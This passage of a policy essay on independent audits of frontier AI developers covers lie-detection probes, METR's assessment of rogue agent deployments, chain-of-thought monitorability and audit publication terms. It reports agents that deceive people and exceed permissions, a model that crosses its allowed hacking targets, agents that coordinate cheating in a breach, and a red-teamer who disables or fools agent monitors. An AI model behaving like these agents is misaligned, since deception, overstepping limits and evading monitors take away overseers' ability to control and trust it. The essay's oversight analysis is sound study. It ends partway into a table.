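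These exchange rates are rough because every score is a lower bound, and a better method might score higher with the same access. In the study, for example, the researchers compressed each hidden layer to 256 numbers so that a small probe could read it. When they applied a standard statistical method to the uncompressed layer, the score for Mistral with 3,000 transcripts rose from 0.971 to 0.994.

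The scores without hidden layers are probably also too low, because the probe received each reply as a compressed count of word fragments, without their order. A human auditor could look up Bishkek, or ask the model about it again in a new conversation. The 3,000 transcripts covered only about 300 different statements, so new statements might have helped more than further replies about the same ones. Better methods could move the exchange rate in either direction.

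### Unfamiliar lies

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on familiar kinds and 0.67 on new ones.

In one of the new settings, a user states a harmful purpose and asks the model to choose the right answer to a question about a dangerous subject. The reply counts as a lie if the model picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions. Llama's probes scored 0.57 there with word probabilities and 0.49 with all the hidden layers, which is no better than guessing. More training data also tended to make probes that used the hidden layers slightly worse on new lies.

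Goyal and colleagues suggest that the extra detail let the probes specialise in the lies they were trained on. But when Qwen falsely denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question, its probes improved from 0.63 with only the text to 0.87 with full access.

Other recent work also complicates the result of the 2025 game. Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2026) built Liars' Bench and, according to Goyal and colleagues' summary, found that existing detectors consistently fail on some kinds of lie, especially those the transcript alone doesn't reveal. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2026) found that white-box probes were only slightly better than black-box ones at detecting deception.

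Access to a model's internals is therefore most valuable when the auditor knows what to look for and has examples to learn from. Goyal and colleagues had both, because they knew which replies were lies. An auditor worried that a new model deceives people in some unforeseen way may have neither. For now, this weakens the case for requiring access to internals in every audit, but researchers can develop better detectors on open-weight models without seeing any company's secrets.

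The study also leaves much of the access dispute unaddressed. Its probes received neither weights nor training data, so it can't explain why the better-equipped team won the 2025 game. It measures compute by the size of a probe, whereas an auditor testing agents on week-long tasks would need to pay for computers to run them. None of its three tasks tests whether a company can control its own agents.

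### What four companies showed METR

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The assessment covered the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026.

All four companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought. They also gave METR non-public information about what the models could do, how the companies used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was going. METR summarizes these contributions together and says it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

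METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. To assess means, it used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

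To judge the agents' motives, METR used its own tests, public reports, and incidents that the companies disclosed privately. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

The most unusual evidence about opportunity came from inside Anthropic, where a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's agents. Acting as a rogue model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR concluded that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. A model's chain of thought offers a similar view of its plans, so METR thought current models would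 find the monitors very hard to beat.

This conclusion depends on models needing to write down their reasoning. METR had information about the models' architecture indicating that none of the companies' most capable models could reason at length without a chain of thought. Anthropic withheld information about architecture, among other things, from METR's embedded team in October, but an auditor may need only one fact about a design, and sharing that fact reveals much less than sharing the whole design.

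METR also relied on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look readable. Reasoning trained that way might not reflect what the model is doing. The statements are useful evidence, but an auditor who could inspect the training code and records would not have to rely on them.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. It did not think they could hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one running against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible in the following months.

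This result is more useful than a score on a single model because it covers the company's monitoring as well as the model's abilities. METR does not list weights or activations among the things the companies provided. However, the companies took part voluntarily, and METR let any of them leave without public notice until they approved the use of their non-public information, so a company that disliked the early findings could have withdrawn. METR says its need for good relationships with developers influenced the decision to allow this.

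### What METR asked for next

In October 2026 METR published a proposal for assessing the alignment of a developer's models. Mother Jones describes it as an attempt at a comprehensive way to understand the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. For the earlier report, METR had tested finished models and relied on companies for much of the other information. It now wanted employee-level access to code, which would let outside researchers run their own experiments. OpenAI acknowledged that its November agreement with METR would be narrower.

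Access to training code would let auditors test explanations of a model's behavior. Suppose a model often cheats on programming tasks, and the auditor suspects that training rewarded cheating. With access to only the finished model, the auditor can count how often it cheats and read its reasoning. With the training code and enough computing power, the auditor could change the reward, retrain a smaller model and see whether it cheats less often. This would be much better evidence about the cause, although the result might not hold for the original model.

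Auditors may also need to examine earlier versions of a model. The LessWrong post *we need 3rd party training run assessments* gives the example of a developer claiming that no checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) was gaming its training in pursuit of a badly misaligned goal. Full white-box access to the final model isn't enough to verify this claim, because the behaviour may have occurred earlier and left no obvious sign. The post therefore calls for an independent reviewer to examine the private evidence from the training run.

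### Records, people and time

Company records can reveal problems that are too rare for an auditor to find by testing. Suppose an agent tries to disable its monitor once in every 10,000 tasks. An auditor who runs 300 tasks has about a 3% chance of seeing it happen:

$$1 - 0.9999^{300} \approx 0.03$$

A company that has run the agent on a million tasks would expect about 100 attempts to disable monitors. If the company kept good logs, the auditor could learn more by searching them than by testing for several more months. The privately disclosed incidents in METR's report were valuable for the same reason, and ITPro reports that Apollo Research will receive flagged behaviours and intervention records under its agreement with OpenAI. White-box access might also reveal a tendency to disable monitors, but only if the auditor knew how to recognise it in the model's activations.

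Auditors want to talk to staff partly because logs contain only what the company chose to record. An engineer may know that a monitor was switched off for a week, or that a test never worked properly. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said employees help assessors because "they tell you what you're missing." If managers choose who may speak, the auditor may never meet the person with the most important information.

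Von Arx also objected that none of OpenAI's new assessors could read its internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio. Messages written at the time can show what staff knew before a decision and whether anyone disagreed. Later interviews are less reliable because people forget and may want to defend what they did. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

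Reading Slack messages about a particular incident or release decision could help auditors answer questions that they couldn't answer from the model's weights. Companies have good reasons not to open every private conversation to outsiders, but this access would be much narrower. It would still be a poor substitute for testing the model.

Auditors need time to use their access. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days at OpenAI and, Mother Jones reports, delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they considered less reliable than people. With more time, they could have read more of the evidence themselves. More time also lets auditors follow up on what they find. For instance, they might learn of a log in an interview, then use it to design a new test. An auditor who has full access for only a week may have to stop after the interview.

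Goyal and colleagues name internal documents, deployment logs and the length of an audit as resources that researchers could study with their method. They measured none of these, so the case for giving auditors records, interviews and time still depends on reasoning and individual examples. An experiment could give several teams the same model and vary how many days each team has or whether it can question the developers. The results would help companies and auditors decide whether another month on site would be more useful than access to another layer of the model.

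## What audit-friendly measures cost developers, and how far the cost can be cut

Almost everything an auditor might ask for costs the developer something. Training code is worth money to a rival, logs contain customers' conversations, and an extra month of on-site auditing can delay a release. Developers have documented some of these costs in detail, while others are still mostly fears. The cost often depends on what auditors can take away as well as what they see, so many remedies deal with the rooms and servers they use and the contracts they sign.

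### Copying by rivals

The Reuters story *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*, published in The Indian Express, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI fear embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. An evaluator could simply remember a better training method, whereas stealing a model's weights requires moving a very large file. This is a fear about what evaluators might do, and it is hard to quantify.

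Employees know the same secrets, so keeping auditors out removes only part of the risk of leaks. A major feature of Astra's architecture reached the press days before OpenAI released the model.

Anthropic's remedy is to limit how many people learn each secret. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic, et l'entreprise ne pourra pas les faire taire*, even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the work of METR's embedded team. Anthropic withholds its architecture by default but says it will generally try to share it, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. This arrangement may be enough for an auditor who needs a single fact, as METR did for its Frontier Risk Report.

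Rivals can also copy a model without inside information through distillation, which requires only the model's answers to a large number of questions. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its main model, Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

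| Developer accused | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | What Anthropic says it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies that would pass Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer use and, later, Claude's reasoning traces |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and use of tools |

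Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account records and, in some cases, information from other firms that had seen the same activity. It caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

These are one company's claims about its competitors. Anthropic supports restrictions on chip exports to China, and it used the same post to argue that distillation strengthens the case for them. It published totals and described its methods, but not the underlying records. It also gave no estimate of lost revenue or of how much the other companies' models improved. The post therefore provides fairly detailed evidence of large-scale copying, but weak evidence of how much the copying cost Anthropic.

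An audit usually needs far fewer queries than the customer accounts in Anthropic's post made. The largest lie-detection test by Goyal and colleagues used 3,000 transcripts per model, about 2% of the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, the smallest of the three campaigns. A limit on queries could therefore permit a useful audit while preventing copying on the scale Anthropic described. The comparison is rough because an auditor may see raw reasoning that customers don't, which could make each transcript more useful to a copier.

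Distillation also affects outside researchers by prompting stricter identity checks. Anthropic tightened these checks in its programmes for education, security research and startups after finding that people often set up fraudulent accounts through them. It has also built classifiers to detect suspicious patterns and is working on making Claude's answers less useful for training. Anthropic hasn't said how much these measures reduce copying.

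### Sensitive findings and customer data

An audit produces new secrets. When METR and Redwood looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, their notes listed ways to get past it. Anyone who stole the notes would not have had to find the weaknesses themselves.

The simplest remedy is to fix a weakness before describing it in public. Another, suggested by Brundage and colleagues, is for auditors to give the full report to the company's board, its executives and sometimes a regulator, and to publish a summary or redacted version. Anthropic did something similar with its own sabotage risk report, giving METR the unredacted text. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses both the report's argument and the redactions in the public version.

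Some weaknesses take longer to fix, but a developer can still publish how serious they are without explaining how to exploit them. OpenAI did this in September when it reported that Astra could sometimes get past its monitors.

If customer data is exposed, people other than the developer bear much of the harm. Logs can contain medical questions, unreleased software and business plans. Removing names may not be enough to hide who sent a message. In its distillation inquiry, Anthropic traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers using request metadata, such as the time a message was sent and where it came from.

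A developer can protect customers' privacy by letting auditors study how its own staff use the model. OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor in a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from inside the company. But auditors learn little this way about criminals or vulnerable users, who behave differently from software engineers at OpenAI.

When an auditor's question is about the public, the developer could run the search on its own servers and return only counts. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI system summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share. The auditor then has to trust the summary, which is awkward if the model being audited wrote it.

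### Lawsuits and investors

Engineers may have vague worries about a safeguard for months. An audit can turn those worries into a dated record of the problem and of when managers learned about it. In an American lawsuit, the other side can usually demand relevant documents, including unpublished reports. Goyal and colleagues mention a wave of lawsuits over harm related to chatbots, and a plaintiff in one of them would want to know whether an auditor had warned the company.

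Investors could also use audit findings against a developer. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic has filed an S-1, the document a company submits to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before offering shares to the public. Suppose a company told investors that its safeguards were strong while it held an audit report describing them as weak. If the share price later fell because a safeguard failed, shareholders could argue that the company had misled them.

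The antitrust suit of September 2026 is some evidence that plaintiffs will use what companies say about safety, because it relies partly on executives' public statements. It doesn't rely on an audit finding, so it is only indirect evidence for the fear that plaintiffs will use audits.

Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours, which are legal protections for researchers and auditors who act in good faith and follow established practices. They want these protections written so that there is no gap in liability for harm. Such a rule would protect the auditor more than the company. The company's best protection is probably to fix what the auditor finds and keep a record of the repair, which could help it show a court that it took care. A company could also avoid bad findings by not looking for problems, which becomes more tempting the harder courts are on companies that knew about a problem.

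### Delay

A rough example, with hypothetical figures, shows why developers care so much about release dates. Suppose a company has revenue of \$60 billion a year and expects a new model to add 10%, or \$6 billion a year. If the model is ready but has to wait four weeks for an audit, the company defers

$$\$60\text{ billion} \times 0.10 \times \frac{4}{52} \approx \$0.46\text{ billion}$$

This is about 460 times the \$1 million that Brundage and colleagues give as the minimum cost of an AAL-2 audit.

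Only the weeks after the model is ready count, so the figure falls if part of the audit runs alongside training.

| Weeks of the audit done during training | Weeks the finished model waits | Revenue deferred |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | \$0.46 billion |
| 2 | 2 | \$0.23 billion |
| 3 | 1 | \$0.12 billion |
| 4 | 0 | None |

The last row is optimistic because the finished model doesn't exist during training. Auditors can still do much of the slow work early, such as interviewing staff, checking security, examining the monitors and trying out their tests on unfinished versions. They then repeat the most important tests on the final model. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar division, with periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, and quicker reviews when something important changes. Starting early saves time, but it lets the auditor see unfinished models and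 training methods that the company might otherwise have kept private.

The example doesn't distinguish deferred revenue from lost profit. If every later model also comes out four weeks later, the company eventually receives much of the money, but if the next model replaces this one on the original date, it loses four weeks of extra sales. The example also leaves out competition, which could make the loss larger. If customers worth 1% of the company's revenue left for a rival during the wait and stayed away for a year, that would cost another \$0.6 billion.

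The best documented delays came from developers' own safety work. For example, OpenAI paused training for two weeks in August, which also gave it time to strengthen its security logs, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases" and gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back. It hasn't published how much revenue this deferred.

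OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers. An auditor who took part in those reviews would add less delay than one who started after they ended. Keeping better records costs money even when it causes no delay. OpenAI monitors every use of Astra in which the model operates tools, and says this takes significant computing power.

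### Why auditors want readable reasoning and customers don't get it

A model's chain of thought is among the most useful things a developer can show an auditor. But rivals want to train on it, and keeping it readable may mean giving up cheaper ways to run the model.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why a model's written reasoning is informative. Its contributors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Most frontier models are transformers, which process each token (a piece of text) through a fixed stack of layers. Results can move up the stack but not back down. To reason further from a conclusion reached in the top layer, the model has to write it out as text and read it in again. The text serves as its working memory, so on a sufficiently hard task some of the reasoning has to appear there.

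On an easier task, the model may write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to. A clean chain of thought is then weak evidence of good behaviour, because the model could have done the relevant reasoning internally. Even on a hard task, the text may leave out part of the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues therefore recommend using the chain of thought alongside other safety methods.

A model's chain of thought still often reveals more than its answer. Developers commonly reward a model for getting the right result, regardless of its reasoning, so training puts less pressure on the reasoning to look harmless. In experiments, models have written things like "Let's hack" before cheating. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that OpenAI has also used chains of thought to reduce misbehaviour in its own models, so they benefit developers as well as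 auditors.

A model's reasoning can also help an auditor tell whether it misunderstood an instruction or disregarded it. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises with a limited set of permitted targets. Astra completed an attack on outside software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. The institute found from Astra's reasoning that it had often recognised the limits and gone beyond them anyway. The behaviour became much less common when the testers stated that anything not listed was off limits.

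Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, led the investigation of the Hugging Face breach and wrote that the work would have been badly hampered without the chains of thought, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar cómo "piensa" la IA* (2026).

Developers have a commercial reason to hide a model's written reasoning from customers, because training another model on worked solutions improves it more than training it on answers alone. Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would have produced training data in bulk, and that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

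There is also a safety argument for hiding a model's reasoning from customers. Korbak and colleagues warn that if customers could read all of it, a company might feel pressure to train the reasoning to look safe, to avoid embarrassment or legal trouble, and the text would then reveal less. They make no recommendation on whether to show it to users. But neither this argument nor the commercial one is a strong reason to hide the reasoning from a few vetted auditors, who can read it on the developer's own computers.

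### How readable reasoning can be lost

A developer can make a model's reasoning less readable without meaning to. If training rewards only correct results, the reasoning may drift from ordinary English with more training. If the developer rewards shorter reasoning to save money, the model may skip steps an auditor needs to see. Rewarding answers that look good can also affect the reasoning, since the same weights produce both.

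Developers can also change a model's architecture. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) reports that part of Astra uses a looped transformer, which sends information through the same block of layers several times before the model writes anything. Each pass can do some reasoning, but the intermediate results stay as numbers that people can't read.

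Looped transformers appeal to developers because they can use less computing power. Kahn cites studies in which they matched standard transformers with 50% to 90% less. If those savings held for a whole frontier model, a company that kept the standard design would need between two and ten times as much computing power for the same performance. OpenAI uses the method for only part of Astra and hasn't said how much computing power it saves. Hidden reasoning is also harder to distil, so the change may protect a trade secret as well as save money.

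Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought. He and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. Before Pachocki replied, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the reports were true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several other experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, argued that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

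Kokotajlo's point is persuasive because this cost is hard for one company to bear alone. A developer can show an auditor its existing chains of thought fairly cheaply, but turning down a design that would halve its computing bill is much more expensive, especially if its rivals adopt that design.

### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released Astra and reported that its reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, which quotes the system card, the decline was "substantial" and appeared across most output lengths.

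One set of more than 13,000 tasks measured how well a model could control its own chain of thought. The testers told the model to change its reasoning in some way and counted how often it succeeded. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the Financial Express gives these results:

| Model | Followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

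OpenAI wants a low score here, even though following instructions is usually good, because if a model can shape its reasoning on request, an auditor has less reason to treat the text as a record of how it reached its answer. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information, and that in one evaluation it wrote less after learning that someone was monitoring its reasoning.

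Most of the worst results came from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, so they show the model's capabilities rather than its usual behaviour. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text. It also reported that Astra was better aligned than Sol and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in the simulation of internal tasks. This is encouraging, but if the monitor relied partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop in flags could be because Astra's reasoning revealed less.

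Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) quotes him as saying that understanding what models can do "gets harder" as they become more capable. If he is right, keeping the old architecture would not be enough to keep monitoring from becoming harder. Comparing Astra with Sol can't show whether he is right, because more than the architecture changed between them.

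The trend continued in November. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. OpenAI also said it had strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation.

Measuring how well a model's chain of thought can be monitored takes little effort. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scores for legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text includes the steps needed to reach the answer). A developer can get both by giving a standard prompt to any capable language model. Acting on a bad score is a greater burden. Korbak and colleagues suggest that a developer might return to an earlier version of the model if readability falls during training, or explain in the system card why it chose an architecture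 with less readable reasoning. They also caution against promising to preserve chains of thought in all circumstances, because training the reasoning directly might sometimes make a model safer.

OpenAI says Astra's results show the need for ways to audit alignment that don't depend on the chain of thought. It is investigating several options, including monitoring the model's activations. Outside auditors would need white-box access, or something close to it, to monitor activations themselves. A developer that lets its models' reasoning become less readable may therefore save on computing now but later face requests for information it guards much more closely.

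### Checking claims without exposing secrets

A secure room lets an auditor read secrets without taking copies. Under the strictest rules, the auditor leaves phones and laptops outside and works on a company computer that can't send files elsewhere. The company checks any notes for confidential material before the auditor takes them out. Brundage and colleagues suggest limiting the most sensitive documents to one or two members of the audit team, under a stricter nondisclosure agreement.

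Frontier developers have already tried looser versions of this. METR's six embedded staff use Anthropic's hardware, office space and internal systems, and Reuters describes their access as roughly equivalent to that of the company's risk assessment teams. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach worked at OpenAI's offices on much tighter terms. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. On-site work makes it much harder to copy files, but people still remember what they read, so it protects weights and customer data better than an idea for training a model.

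Remote queries give auditors less access to the developer's secrets. The developer keeps the model on its own servers, which run the auditor's tests, return only the agreed outputs and log every request. Outside testers have used frontier models this way without receiving the weights. But Goyal and colleagues cite research showing that people can use ordinary queries to infer a model's characteristics, recover some of its training data or find ways around its safeguards. Limiting the number of queries and checking who sends them reduce these risks but don't remove them.

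Developers could extend the method to a model's internals. In the lie-detection experiment, one hidden layer gave most of the benefit of white-box access, and the probe that read it was tiny. An auditor could send such a probe to the developer, whose servers would apply it to the hidden layer and return one score per transcript, so the auditor would never see the layer. Goyal and colleagues' results suggest this could work for familiar kinds of lie, though their experiment did not test it.

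In both versions the auditor has to trust that the developer ran the right model. Protected hardware is meant to solve this. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't read. An audit would work in four steps:

1. The developer loads the encrypted model into the sealed area, and the auditor loads the encrypted tests.
2. The processor produces a signed statement identifying the exact software and files inside.
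3. Both sides check the statement and release the keys that let the processor decrypt the files.
4. The tests run, and only the result both sides agreed on comes out.

The auditor learns nothing else about the weights, and the developer can't see the tests and prepare for them. Both still have to trust the company that made the processor, and a flaw in the processor's design could expose both the weights and the tests. A frontier model also runs across many processors, so all of them and the connections between them would need protection.

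Cryptographic proofs could reduce the need to trust the hardware. The developer first publishes a short fingerprint of its model,

$$c = H(W, r)$$

where $W$ is the weights, $r$ is a secret random number and $H$ is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code. The code reveals practically nothing about the weights, but the developer can't later find a different model that matches it. When the auditor sends a question $x$, the developer returns an answer $y$ with a zero-knowledge proof. This is a mathematical demonstration that $y$ came from running $x$ through the model with fingerprint $c$, and it doesn't reveal $W$ or $r$.

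Such a proof would catch the cheating in Goyal and colleagues' second experiment, in which the developer returned the model's answer to a different case. The auditor would not need confidence scores or hidden layers to detect it. But producing a proof takes far more computing than producing the answer, and researchers have mostly demonstrated the technique on models much smaller than frontier ones.

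Using protected hardware and zero-knowledge proofs to audit frontier models is still a proposal. Brundage and colleagues asked governments, philanthropists and developers to pay for the research and early trials that their two highest assurance levels would need. Using the fingerprint alone is much cheaper. An on-site auditor could watch the developer compute it for both the model under test and the model customers use, and confirm that the two fingerprints match.

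## Who decides what an auditor may publish

A secure room can stop auditors from taking files home, but they still have to write a report, and their contract with the developer determines how much of what they saw can go into it. The terms of publication matter as much as access, because if auditors could see everything but publish nothing, the public would still have to take the developer's word.

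### When the evidence is also a trade secret

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises METR's July 2026 proposal for what a full investigation of an incident like the Hugging Face breach should find out. Investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were running, how the agents' reasoning developed and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, including whether particular reinforcement learning led to the behaviour. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data, which is much the same access a competitor would want in order to copy those models.

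The report on the breach contains smaller examples. METR describes the agents' transcripts as extremely long and notes that OpenAI removed some figures to protect its intellectual property. A rival might use such figures to learn how long OpenAI's agents can work on one task. But transcript length also determines how much a monitor has to read to catch an agent misbehaving.

OpenAI removed part of an agent's name for the same reason, so the agent that organised much of the others' work appears in the report as "PHASEONE[big]". METR and Redwood mention in a summary of the findings that it had a larger budget than another agent with the same task, so the missing part may have revealed that budget.

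Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, doesn't think trade secrets should prevent outside investigators from getting access. She points out that outside experts get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property, according to The Indian Express's *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. This is a good argument for letting investigators see secrets, but it doesn't settle what they may publish, because an inspector can study a reactor's design without publishing the drawings.

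### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the outside investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. Their agreement with OpenAI set seven questions and covered how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in the attack. It did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion went, or how well OpenAI had investigated it and planned to prevent another.

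Almost all the investigators' data came from 7 to 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after 13 July, but the investigators could not examine either. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, said the intrusion into OpenAI was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. OpenAI's own 38-page report covered the full two months, but in less depth than METR's 91-page report. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, so they can't confirm its account of the intrusion.

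OpenAI first invited the team from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. The researchers could study the agents' logs only at OpenAI's offices, and Cotra said they stayed until ten each night. In their first private report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had put the datasets together. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August to clear up those questions and run more experiments. In their second report, they warned that the data was incomplete, and on a third visit, on 15 and 16 August, they received a fuller set of transcripts.

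The extra transcripts changed the findings. The team had thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage of a joint project. On the third visit, they learned that it was an agent's name, usually the agent organising much of the work. If the investigation had ended after the first two days, its report could have missed one of the main organisers of the agents' cheating. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the researchers back, which METR said greatly strengthened the report. But the agreement had guaranteed only two days, and the later visits depended on OpenAI's willingness to allow them.

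OpenAI agreed from the start that the team could describe the scope and terms of the investigation in broad outline, but OpenAI had the right to redact any other non-public information. Most of the evidence came from OpenAI's private records, so this right covered most of what the investigators had learned. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, again citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. Readers can get the main point from a paraphrase, but they can't judge how certain an agent was or how well it understood that it was breaking the rules.

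The two sides also tried to agree on wording to describe anything OpenAI redacted. If they couldn't agree on how to describe an important redaction, a statement at the top of the report would say so. The published statement says that OpenAI made no redactions important to the conclusions except those noted in the report. Readers have the investigators' word for this but can't examine what OpenAI removed.

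OpenAI also commented on parts of the draft that contained no secrets. In response, the investigators corrected errors and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They acknowledged that METR depends on good relationships with companies, and that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They wrote that these concerns "impacted judgment calls" as they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They stood by their substantive claims and conclusions.

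The investigators deserve credit for the admission, which reveals a problem that better publication terms would only partly solve. A writer who worries about being shut out next time may soften a sentence without the developer asking. METR accepted about $400,000 in computing credits to run its analysis but took no payment for the investigation, so a fee can't explain the pressure. Readers know that the pressure affected the report but not which passages it changed.

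OpenAI said the collaboration had set an important precedent and that it would use the lessons to better support future independent investigations. METR and Redwood, which had received about 1,300 transcripts while OpenAI was still investigating the incident, also called the collaboration an excellent precedent.

### The October negotiations

Developers have controlled some reports more tightly than others. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text, a condition METR said applied to none of its other published reports. For METR's Frontier Risk Report in 2026, the four participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

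Anthropic had already tried a different arrangement, in which an outside reviewer could read what it redacted. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, compared the full text with the public version, and found the redactions justified on balance. Readers could not see what Anthropic had removed, but METR had seen it and could publicly object. This makes it riskier for a developer to hide an embarrassing fact by calling it confidential.

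In a September essay, Dario Amodei promised publication "without editorial control". On 5 October, more than three weeks later, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed, one of them said. Reuters also saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are common in the technology industry, but most companies that sign them aren't trying to inform the public about a risk.

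Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and choice of what to publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked and the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions.

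These replies are compatible with much of what Reuters' sources described. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted to approve some reports, and OpenAI doesn't need to approve a whole text if it can remove the evidence that makes a finding convincing. A right of approval still gives a company more control, because it can stop a report entirely, whereas a company that can only redact has to let the conclusions appear.

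According to Reuters, the terms Anthropic announced on 15 October divide evaluators into three tiers. Those in the first tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Those in the third have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. METR is the only evaluator in the third tier so far.

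Anthropic has a reasonable case for starting new evaluators in the first tier, since it can't know how well an unfamiliar organisation will protect its secrets. But this means Anthropic decides when an evaluator has earned the freedom to criticise it. SecureBio, for example, is in the first tier, and Anthropic said it would consider giving it more access and wider publication rights after its current review. An evaluator in that position has a reason to keep its first reports polite.

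### What the contracts allow

OpenAI announced its four agreements a month after Anthropic. The table compares their terms with Anthropic's terms for METR and SecureBio. The information on Anthropic comes from Reuters, Infobae and the broadcaster CNA, and the information on OpenAI comes from Transluce, thezvi and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A dash means that none of these sources states the term.

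| Developer and auditor | Scope | Length | Talks with staff | Grounds for redaction | Right to disclose redactions | Unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
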